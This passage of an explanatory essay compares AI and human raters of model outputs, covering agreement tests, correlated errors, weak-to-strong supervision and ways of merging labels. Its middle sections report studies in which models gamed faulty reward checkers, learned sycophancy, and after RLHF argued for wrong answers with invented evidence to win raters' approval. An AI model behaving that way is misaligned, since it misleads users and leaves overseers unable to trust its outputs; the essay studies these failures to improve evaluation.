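Suppose the AI rater matches the others better than the left-out person does on 10 of 100 examples, worse on 18 and equally well on 72. Ties count for both, so the AI rater scores on 82% of the examples and the person on 90%. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, which lowers the person's share to 70%. The AI rater's 12-point lead is then statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01, before applying the stricter threshold in step 6). With the allowance of 0.1 that they suggest for crowd-workers, its lead is only 2 points, which is not significant.

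The AI rater can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, and the allowance is larger against experts because they cost more. The choice of allowance often decides the result, so anyone who reads that a model passed needs to know which one the researchers used. Nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost none did when it was below 0.05.

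GPT-4o passed on six of ten datasets and Mistral 7B on one of eight, with the suggested allowances and no worked examples in the prompt. No model passed on comparisons of chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a task. On pictures of skin lesions, all the models passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

The procedure assumes that the same people label all the examples, which is rare when hundreds of crowd-workers each label a few. Omar and colleagues avoid this assumption by drawing three human labels for each example, replacing one with the AI rater's, and checking that disagreement does not grow by more than 10%. Even with the best prompt for each model, eighteen models from 2024 to 2026 passed in 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

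Both tests measure agreement with people, so they can't detect a mistake that the people share. Calderon and colleagues prove that the highest possible score goes to an AI rater that always gives the majority's label, whether or not the majority is right. Suppose three people all prefer long answers, which leads them to the same wrong choice on 30 of 100 pairs, and they all choose correctly on the other 70. An AI rater that gets all 100 pairs right will match them on only 70, while each person will match the other two on all 100. This 30-point gap exceeds even the allowance for experts, so the perfect rater fails, while an AI rater with the same preference for long answers passes easily.

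Something similar happened with a set of news summaries, where human raters gave 89% the top mark for consistency with the source. Mistral 7B gave similarly high marks and passed on this criterion, although its marks across the whole dataset correlated at only .12 with people's. Other models gave top marks about 30% of the time and did far worse. A rater that gives nearly everything full marks will agree with lenient people even if it can't tell a faithful summary from an unfaithful one.

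When people's errors are mostly individual slips, passing the test is a good sign that an AI rater is accurate. Omar and colleagues knew what each photograph really showed. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. On factual questions, a developer should therefore check a sample against expert answers before relying on the test. Calderon and colleagues describe a version of the test for this purpose, which compares how closely the AI rater and a non-expert match a trusted expert.

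On value questions, the developer may want a model that agrees with the majority, but a model can pass overall and still represent a group badly. Four models passed on rating the safety of chatbot conversations when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When the researchers tested 13 groups separately, by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latino raters.

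The test is also unreliable when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, even a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2, which rules out most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs.

### Where people do better

Like teachers, people who ask an AI a question have private knowledge that outside raters rarely have, because they know what they meant and whether the advice worked. Experience may also help people judge. Calderon and colleagues examined ten aspects of the emotional support that chatbots gave to young queer people. No model could replace the human experts on four of these aspects, which often called for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. However, the models were from 2024, and some of the missing context could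 be added to the prompt.

Unfamiliar cases are a weaker reason to prefer human raters than they used to be. On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to mislead raters, Qwen3-1.7B scored below chance, which suggests that the misleading features swayed it. But the much stronger GLM-5.1 was right 90% of the time. Results are mixed for languages with less training data. When Mikhailov and colleagues asked which of two answers in Yoruba was safer, GPT-4o mini and two large Llama models matched the annotators only 6% of the time, because they almost always picked a winner where people saw a tie. Yet AI raters agreed with people better in Hindi than in English. A developer should test each language instead of assuming that AI raters are reliable only in the well-known ones.

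The strongest reason to keep people involved is that AI raters tend to make the same mistakes. The five best raters in *PRIMEAPE* disagreed with the annotator on about 38% of verdicts. If their errors were independent, all five would be wrong together about 0.38⁵ = 0.8% of the time. But all five gave the same verdict, and the annotator rejected it, on 8.9% of comparisons, more than ten times as often. Choosing raters from different companies did not help much, because models from the same family agreed with each other hardly more than models from different families. If the system under test makes the same mistakes, AI raters will pass them, and adding more raters will make the developer more confident without catching the errors.

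Annotator mistakes may explain some of this overlap. Only one person labelled each pair, and a colleague or the team's lead then reviewed it. If the label is wrong, five models that are right will appear to share an error. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by asking several new people to judge the pairs on which all five models contradict the annotator. The models' errors would still be correlated to some degree, because some comparisons are harder for everyone, but the true figure could be well below 8.9%.

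Low confidence is a good reason to doubt an AI rater, and an easy way to detect it is to swap the order of the answers and see whether the verdict changes. But a person won't necessarily do better. Zhao and colleagues built 100 pairs in which one answer was only slightly more specific than the other, and both human annotators preferred the more specific answer in just one pair. People can't correct the model on cases like these because they see no clear winner either. Sending uncertain cases to a person makes more sense when that person has expertise or can look something up, an approach Google DeepMind has tried in fact-checking.

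### Where AI raters do better

An AI rater that can search the web or run code can check claims that few people would have the patience to verify. A person could do the same, but at $25 an hour, spending ten minutes on each of 30 claims in a long answer would cost $125. Mikhailov and colleagues told their annotators to check facts when necessary, and excluded examples that would need a lot of checking. Human labels are therefore likely to be scarcest for answers whose facts take the most work to verify.

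Even without such tools, AI raters can match people on some technical material. Yang and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is also 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how well the best model and a typical person each agreed with the other human raters. On technical questions, the model scored 0.62 and people scored 0.56. On the broader comparisons of PandaLM, people did much better, scoring 0.92 to the model's 0.75.

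Long outputs also favour AI raters, although less clearly. A model doesn't tire partway through a long document, and Omar and colleagues note that a person can verify only a few such documents. But the preference for longer answers grows with the difference in length, so a model that reads everything may still rate an answer higher because it is longer. Asking the model about one claim or section at a time, as Kraus and Kroll advise for people, would make length less likely to influence the verdict.

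Finally, AI raters are useful when thousands of cases need the same treatment and the rule for judging them is clear. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two AI raters recorded which people or countries a model's answer credited with an achievement. They agreed on 98.4% of 190,607 decisions. Making that many decisions by hand would take a large team of people, each with slightly different habits. When the same raters used a three-level scale to rate how fully each answer acknowledged a claim, agreement fell to 79.1%, mostly because the line between two of the levels was vague.

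An AI rater can also make the same mistake consistently, and a similar model may make it too. People who check a sample of ratings should therefore include cases where the AI raters agree, because checking only disagreements would miss these shared mistakes.

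## What does an AI system learn from biased judgments?

Mistakes that raters share matter even more in labels used for training, because the system can learn them. If 90% of the labels are correct, the trained system may be right almost every time or wrong about the same 10% of cases as its raters, depending on how the errors are spread.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Suppose that careful raters would call a certain kind of answer "accurate" with probability p, and that each label then flips at random with probability r. The label "accurate" can appear because it was chosen and survived, or because the rater meant "inaccurate" and the label flipped:

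observed chance = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r

If a label's probability p is 80% before any flips, randomly flipping 10% of labels lowers the observed probability to 74%, and flipping 30% lowers it to 62%. The more probable label stays the same as long as the flip rate r is below one half, so a learner can still find it but needs more data. When p is close to one half, the number of labels needed is multiplied by about 1/(1 − 2r)², which is 1.6 at a 10% flip rate, 6 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

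Now suppose the raters make no random slips, but are fooled by invented citations. Of 1,000 answers, 100 are inaccurate and cite papers that don't exist, and the raters mark all 100 as accurate. They label the other 900 correctly. The labels are again 90% right, but a learner that can recognise these answers will reproduce the mistake, and more labels will only make it more certain:

| With plenty of labels | Labels correct | Learner correct | Learner agrees with new labels from the same raters |
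|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random flips | 90% | Nearly 100% | About 90% |
| 10% wrong, all on invented citations | 90% | About 90% | Nearly 100% |

A developer who tested both learners on fresh labels from the same raters would pick the worse one.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

A learner that filters out some of its supervisor's mistakes can become better than the supervisor, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied it at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. The performance gap recovered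 (PGR) compares the three:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (larger model with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the larger model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the share of the gap recovered (PGR) ranged from almost zero with the smallest supervisors to above 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. PGR was only about 0.1 on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is what a reward model does. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from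 about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

The larger model, or student, had already learned a lot about these tasks from ordinary text, so the labels mostly had to show it which task to do. But students also copied their supervisors' errors. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's mistakes.

Burns and colleagues then kept the supervisor's accuracy fixed and changed only the pattern of its errors. On a set of science questions, students did much better than their labels when the errors were random. They barely improved on the supervisor when it used only part of the information they had, which made its answers easy to reproduce. In a more extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every question, so that the student could repeat it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002,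 and even with the reward for confidence it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05.

In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. However, the supervisors were small language models, which may be harder to imitate than people. Future systems will have read a lot about how people think, so they may be very good at predicting what a human rater will say, including when the rater is wrong. Burns and colleagues list this among the main differences between their experiments and the problem they care about.

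Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out what this means for choosing between supervisors. In the simplest version of their theory, the supervisor's squared error has a part L that the student is able to represent and a part U that it is not. The student inherits L, filters out U, and adds the error A that it would make even with correct labels. With A = 0.5, two supervisors might compare like this:

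| | L | U | Supervisor's error (L + U) | Student's error (A + L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Supervisor 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |

The less accurate supervisor can produce the better student. Li and Cai also prove that, in general, a developer cannot tell which supervisor is the better choice from any amount of unlabelled data, even by training a student on each and comparing the students. The developer needs some correct labels, and how many depends on the number of supervisors, not on the complexity of the student. The theory covers linear learners, so it is only a rough guide to language models, but experiments with language models are consistent with it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) paired four small supervisors with three larger students on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the student's gain depends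 on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy.

Recent attempts to raise the PGR have had mixed success. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit predictions without limit and see the PGR each time. Calculating the PGR requires correct labels, which a real developer in this position would lack. The researchers then tried one of the agents' best methods on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was 0.5 points, small enough to be chance. They suspect they failed to draw out the model's knowledge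 because they prompted it only for a one-letter choice between two answers.

### Errors that a system can learn to trigger

The student in those experiments learned from a fixed set of labels, but a system trained by reinforcement learning can produce more of whatever its rater wrongly rewards.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on something else about the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Random errors weaken the training signal by a simple factor:

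remaining signal = 1 − share of wrong answers passed − share of right answers failed

If a checker passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 20% of right ones, right answers get an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect checker, so training is slower but still moves towards right answers. When both error rates equal r, the difference shrinks by the same factor of 1 − 2r as before.

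Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested both kinds of error by training two language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. An exact checker supplied the reward, and the researchers planted faults in it:

| Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
| Fails right answers written in a common format | Slower training, similar final accuracy |
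| Passes wrong answers that are nearly right | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stalls at a lower level |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

Wrongly failing answers that used a particular format did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the format and then kept improving. Wrongly passing answers that contained a particular word did much more harm, and how much depended on the word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put it at the start of their answers and mostly went on reasoning correctly. Models rewarded for "python" began to write imitation computer code followed by a made-up result, such as −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637.

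The checker's initial error rate didn't reliably predict the outcome, as training could collapse even if the checker at first passed very few wrong answers. In one comparison, errors on only one side of the right answer led to collapse, while more frequent errors on both sides led only to a plateau. These faults were planted in a simple task, so the results don't show how often real checkers have them. But they do show that accuracy on a fixed set of answers isn't enough for a developer to judge a checker safe.

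Reward models have less obvious faults, and training exploits them more gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), with one reward model standing in for people's true preferences and smaller ones trained to imitate it. When the researchers picked the answer that an imitation scored highest out of many, the true score roughly followed this curve:

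gain in true score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the system's usual ones, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the imitation's errors offset that improvement. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the imitation, so the researchers could predict where the gain would peak.

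### Do raters teach systems to flatter?

The best-studied rater weakness that training might exploit is a liking for flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer lowered an assistant's accuracy by up to 27%.

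To see whether raters encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data using 23 features, such as being more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a model to predict the human choices from these features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also helped, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

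The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a flattering answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had generated 4,096 flattering answers to each misconception and used the one that a similar reward model scored highest. A correction with an explanation usually scored above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

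Reinforcement learning against this reward model increased some forms of flattery in Claude 2, including praise for work that the user said they liked. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, two of the three forms they measured became less common.

Newer studies suggest that raters' taste for agreement is weaker than many people assumed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human preferences and used an AI grader to score how far each answer agreed with the user:

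| Preference data | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowd-workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the raters' preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, so it was often justified. Raters differed when users made unjustified moral claims. The more agreeable answer led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified preferences could cause problems. If users are right in most of the examples, a system may learn to agree with users in general, rather than only when they are right.

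Using an AI rater doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with AI raters whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising them led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts in which the user showed a bias, public reward models gave a higher average score to answers that agreed with the user than to answers that corrected them.

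Some of the flattery in finished systems does not come from raters. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points, without further training.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) investigated when flattery appears during training. They took three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and ran three tests of flattery on the copies their developers had published from each stage. Before any training as assistants, the models sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time when choosing between two positions. Training them to imitate example answers raised this to between 80% and 92%. Training on preferences then increased flattery in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average, and reduced it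 in four others. The average change across all nine was about 0.3 points.

This is good evidence that preference labels are not the main source of flattery in these models. Raters may still be an indirect source, because developers often use existing assistants to write the example answers, and those assistants may have learned to flatter from earlier raters. Sharma and colleagues also argue that a reward that strongly penalised flattery should have trained it out. The raters may therefore have done more harm by failing to penalise flattery than by rewarding it.

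### Training that makes answers harder to check

A system can also win approval by hiding its mistakes better. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs. Both tasks had known right answers, but the reward came from imitations of human judgment. For questions, they used a reward model fitted either to people's verdicts on similar arguments or to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded any code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

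They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which were which. Readers had three minutes per question and programmers ten minutes per program. The systems became hardly any more accurate, but people approved their answers more often and judged them less well:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that people approved, before and after |
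|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

On questions with two possible answers, an error rate of 59% is worse than tossing a coin. The raters used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the later programs, so they had not become lazy. The question-answering system had learned to argue more consistently for wrong answers and to invent more convincing evidence, including statistics. The programming system wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the tests people tended to write, even though it never saw those tests.

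When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the models are small and old by current standards, and raters had only three minutes, which is too short to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens. Raters with more time or better tools might have caught more errors. The results are most worrying for work that people can only skim, where higher approval may mean that answers have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

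### When a model learns the wrong target

Replacing raters with a statistical model doesn't help if the developer fits the model to the wrong outcome. In American hospitals, for example, a commercial algorithm helped choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who got extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

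The algorithm predicted the cost of each patient's future care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that this fails because white patients have better access to care, so their care tends to cost more than that of equally sick patients from racial minorities. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one can easily see a doctor and will cost $10,000 next year, while the other can't and will cost $6,000. A model that forecasts both costs perfectly will still rank the first patient as needier.

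This could happen without anyone misjudging a patient, and comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed it. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The study also shows that an auditor can compare possible targets, such as total costs, avoidable costs and the number of active chronic conditions, on a fairly small sample. It used 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data, to find the least distorted target.

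A developer who wants correct answers makes the same mistake by fitting a reward model to users' approval. A better reward model would predict approval more accurately, including approval of persuasive wrong answers. To train for correctness, the developer would need different labels, such as experts' verdicts on whether each claim is true.

### Which of the teachers' errors would do most harm?

Inconsistency would probably do less harm in training labels than the other errors found in teachers' predictions, because a reward model fitted to many labels averages most of it out.

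General optimism is also fairly harmless when raters compare answers, because it cancels out. It becomes harmful when raters only pass or fail each answer. A lenient rater passes answers that are nearly right, which is one of the faults that stalled training in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. The system stops improving once almost every answer passes, because its better and worse answers get the same rating.

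Group bias would do the most harm, although it is the smallest of the three in the A-level data. If half of the pupils are girls and their predictions are 0.15 of a grade more generous, the gap contributes only 0.075² ≈ 0.006 to a mean squared error of 1.81, or about 0.3%. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the gap, but a capable learner can pick it up because it follows a recognisable feature.

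The harm from a bias in human ratings depends on whether the system controls the feature that raters respond to. If raters are harsher on answers to people who write in a particular dialect, the system may learn to serve those people worse, but it can't change who is asking. If they favour answers that are long, confident or flattering, the system can give every answer those qualities.

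## How can separate human and model scores be merged?

A developer who has both human and AI ratings of the same answers can merge them with a fixed rule if the person and the model judged without seeing each other's scores. The researchers at the Amsterdam sports school, for example, averaged teachers' and algorithms' rankings of likely dropouts. England also used a fixed rule in 2020, taking the order of pupils from teachers and the number of each grade from a model. The aim is complementarity, where the person and the model together do better than either does alone. This depends on how accurate they are and on whether they make the same mistakes.

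### The best weights for two scores

Suppose that a person and a model each score an answer, and that neither is too high or too low on average. The merged score gives the person a weight of w and the model the rest:

merged score = w × person + (1 − w) × model

Let h and m be the standard deviations of the person's and the model's errors, and r the correlation between those errors. The variance of the merged score's error is then:

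variance = w²h² + (1 − w)²m² + 2w(1 − w)rhm

The last term grows with r because errors in the same direction add up instead of cancelling. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

w = (m² − rhm) / (h² + m² − 2rhm)

If the person's errors have a standard deviation of 1.0, the model's 0.8, and the correlation is 0.3, the person's weight is (0.64 − 0.24) / (1 + 0.64 − 0.48) = 0.40 / 1.16 ≈ 0.34. The merged error has a standard deviation of 0.71, clearly better than the model's 0.8. The benefit shrinks as the correlation rises:

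| Correlation of errors | Person's best weight | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the person's score adds nothing to the model's, although the person is only slightly less accurate. In general, the person's score gets a positive weight only if the correlation r is below m/h.

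Independent errors can therefore matter more than accuracy. If the developer instead added a second AI rater, as accurate as the first and with errors that correlate with the first one's at 0.8, averaging the two would give an error of 0.76, so the less accurate person is the better addition. A person whose errors were unrelated to the model's could have an error of 2.4, three times the model's, and still help as much as the second AI rater.

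To find the weights, the developer needs a criterion for a sample of answers, so that they can calculate the human and model errors and the correlation between them. With a small sample, the estimated weights will be unreliable, and equal weights may be safer. As Dawes argued for linear models in general, crude weights often lose little accuracy. But in this example, a plain average is worse than the model alone when the correlation is above about 0.58.

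The formula also assumes that the developer has already removed any bias. In the A-level data, teachers over-predicted by 0.84 of a grade, which would make a merged forecast 0.29 of a grade too high if the teacher's weight were 0.34. Some error will remain whatever the weights are, because neither forecast can account for the pupil's luck on the day of the exam. The teacher's and model's errors will therefore be correlated even if their methods are completely different.

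### Testing whether people add information

A person can be less accurate than a model and still know something the model doesn't, so comparing their accuracy can't settle whether the person is worth consulting. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test that looks at cases the model cannot tell apart. If two patients have identical records, any model that uses only those records must treat them alike. A doctor who can still pick out the sicker one more often than chance must be using other information. The test works like this:

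1. Pair up cases whose recorded information is identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the human judgments.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judgments, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the previous step many times, for example 1,000.
5. If hardly any of the shuffled versions has as few errors as the original, conclude that people add information.

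The swap test checks for the kind of extra knowledge that C measures in the lens model equation, without assuming that anyone follows a linear rule.

Alur, Laine and colleagues applied it to 3,617 patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors decided whom to admit. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk, adds up points for facts such as blood pressure and haemoglobin. A patient counted as needing admission if they had urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

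| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Decisions that were right | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been almost as safe as the doctors' choices and more accurate. Yet the doctors easily passed the test. In 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts behind the score, swapping the doctors' decisions usually made no difference to accuracy, for instance because they had admitted both patients. Swapping did make a difference in 44 pairs, and the doctors' actual decisions were more accurate than the swapped ones in 42 of those, compared with about 22 expected by chance. Doctors can ask whether a patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out.

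The result shows that the doctors had extra information, but that it changed few decisions. Some of this information may be illusory, because only admitted patients can receive urgent treatment during their stay, so admission itself could produce some of the outcomes that make the decision to admit look right. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decides on the treatment, which limits this problem. A developer can run the same test on AI output by pairing answers that an AI rater scored equally and checking whether people prefer the one that turns out to be correct.

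In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen kind can predict the outcome. In each group they fit a simple regression that predicts the outcome from the human judgment. If the judgment contains no information about the outcome, the regression gives it a weight of zero. They prove that if it does contain some, the regression's squared error is lower than that of every model of the chosen kind by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, apart from a small approximation error.

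They tried the idea on 500 chest X-rays, with eight models and three radiologists looking for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models were about equally good. But for 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30%, all eight models gave the same verdict, "collapsed". The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had the condition and 42 did not:

| | Healthy patients cleared, of 42 | Ill patients missed, of 106 | Right verdicts, of 148 |
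|---|---|---|---|
| All eight models | 0 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 107 |

Alur and colleagues report that the radiologists outperformed every model on this group. This is true on their measure, a kind of correlation that is zero for any model that gives every patient the same verdict. But having a radiologist judge the whole group would have produced at most one more correct verdict.

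The radiologists' verdicts are more useful when merged with the models'. Among patients the models classified as ill, 79% were ill if Radiologist 1 agreed, and 49% if Radiologist 1 disagreed. A hospital could order another test for the 35 patients on whom they disagreed. These figures may overstate how useful the radiologists' verdicts are, because the criterion for illness was the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may have the same habits.

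Evidence from a different task avoids that weakness and gives some support for the idea. People looked at photos of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had got out. A model based on 33 features of the photos was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the most accurate of four sets of participants. But among photos that the model rated alike, people's guesses still helped to predict which groups had escaped.

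### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

Often a developer doesn't need a better score for each answer, only one reliable number, such as the share of a system's outputs that are acceptable. An AI rater can label thousands of outputs cheaply but may be too lenient, while people can check only a few. Prediction-powered inference uses the human-checked sample to measure the AI rater's bias, then subtracts that bias from the cheap estimate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula:

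estimate = average AI label on the unchecked outputs + average of (human label − AI label) on the checked ones

Suppose that an AI rater passes 80% of 10,000 outputs, and that people and the AI rater both label another 200, chosen at random:

| | Person passes | Person fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater passes | 142 | 18 |
| AI rater fails | 8 | 32 |

On these 200, the AI rater passed 160 (80%) and people passed 150 (75%), so the AI rater was 5 points too generous. The estimate is 80% − 5% = 75%. The two labels differ in 13% of cases, so their difference has a variance of 0.13 − 0.05² = 0.1275, and the standard error of the estimate is:

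√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000 + 0.1275 / 200) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points

The 200 human labels alone would have given a standard error of 3.1 points. The 10,000 AI labels alone would have given a standard error of 0.4 points, but the estimate would have been 5 points too high.

If the AI rater's labels barely track people's, the correction adds more noise than it removes. Developers can avoid this by blending the corrected estimate with the plain average of the human labels. The best weight for the corrected estimate is:

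λ = covariance of human and AI labels / (variance of AI labels × (1 + checked / unchecked))

Here that is 0.11 / (0.16 × 1.02) ≈ 0.67, and the standard error drops to 2.4 points. The 200 human labels then give the same precision as about 330 would alone.

The method corrects only the total, so it doesn't show which of the 8,000 passed outputs should have failed. This makes it better suited to comparing two versions of a system than to making a decision about one user's account. It also assumes the human labels are correct. If the people who check the sample mistake invented citations for real ones, the estimate will be too high by the same amount as their labels.

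### Why the saving has a limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove that no unbiased method of this kind can multiply the value of the human labels by more than 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the AI rater's labels and the true ones. They also prove that ρ² is at most one half if the AI rater agrees with the truth no more often than the rated system gives a good answer. In that case, however many AI labels the developer adds, the benefit is at most that of doubling the number of human labels.

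Suppose that a system gives 90 good answers out of 100, and an AI rater judges 90 of the 100 correctly. A rater that passed every answer would be just as accurate. The AI rater makes ten mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. If it misses five of the bad answers and wrongly fails five good ones, ρ² is about 0.2, and each human label is worth only 1.25 labels. In the best case, it catches all ten bad answers and wrongly fails ten good ones, which makes each human label worth 1.8.

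High agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much an AI rater will save. It doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of systems either. Suppose a rater answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and serves as the answer key for two better systems. System A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and System B gets the same 80 plus 15 more. System A matches the rater on 95 questions because it shares 15 of the rater's mistakes. System B shares only 5 and matches on 85, so the better system gets the lower score. In a real test, Llama 3 70B was right on 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and using its answers as the key scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

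In experiments with MMLU and with comparisons of chatbot answers, AI ratings could reduce the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of two, except when leading models of the time rated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. This limit isn't specific to those older models. It applies whenever the system is at least as good at its task as the rater is at judging it, however good the rater is in absolute terms. That matters because developers most want to measure their newest and strongest systems. Dorner and colleagues note that the reduction can be larger when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. A rater that makes half as many mistakes as the system could make each human label worth up to four. The limit also applies to crowd-workers who stand in for experts.

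Allowing some bias in the estimate can help a little. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) jointly estimate the system's failure rate and how often the AI rater misses failures and raises false alarms. They keep the rater's error rates within a range that the human-checked sample makes plausible, which adds some bias but reduces variance. The mean squared error was up to 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when they estimated the rates separately for confident and uncertain verdicts. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

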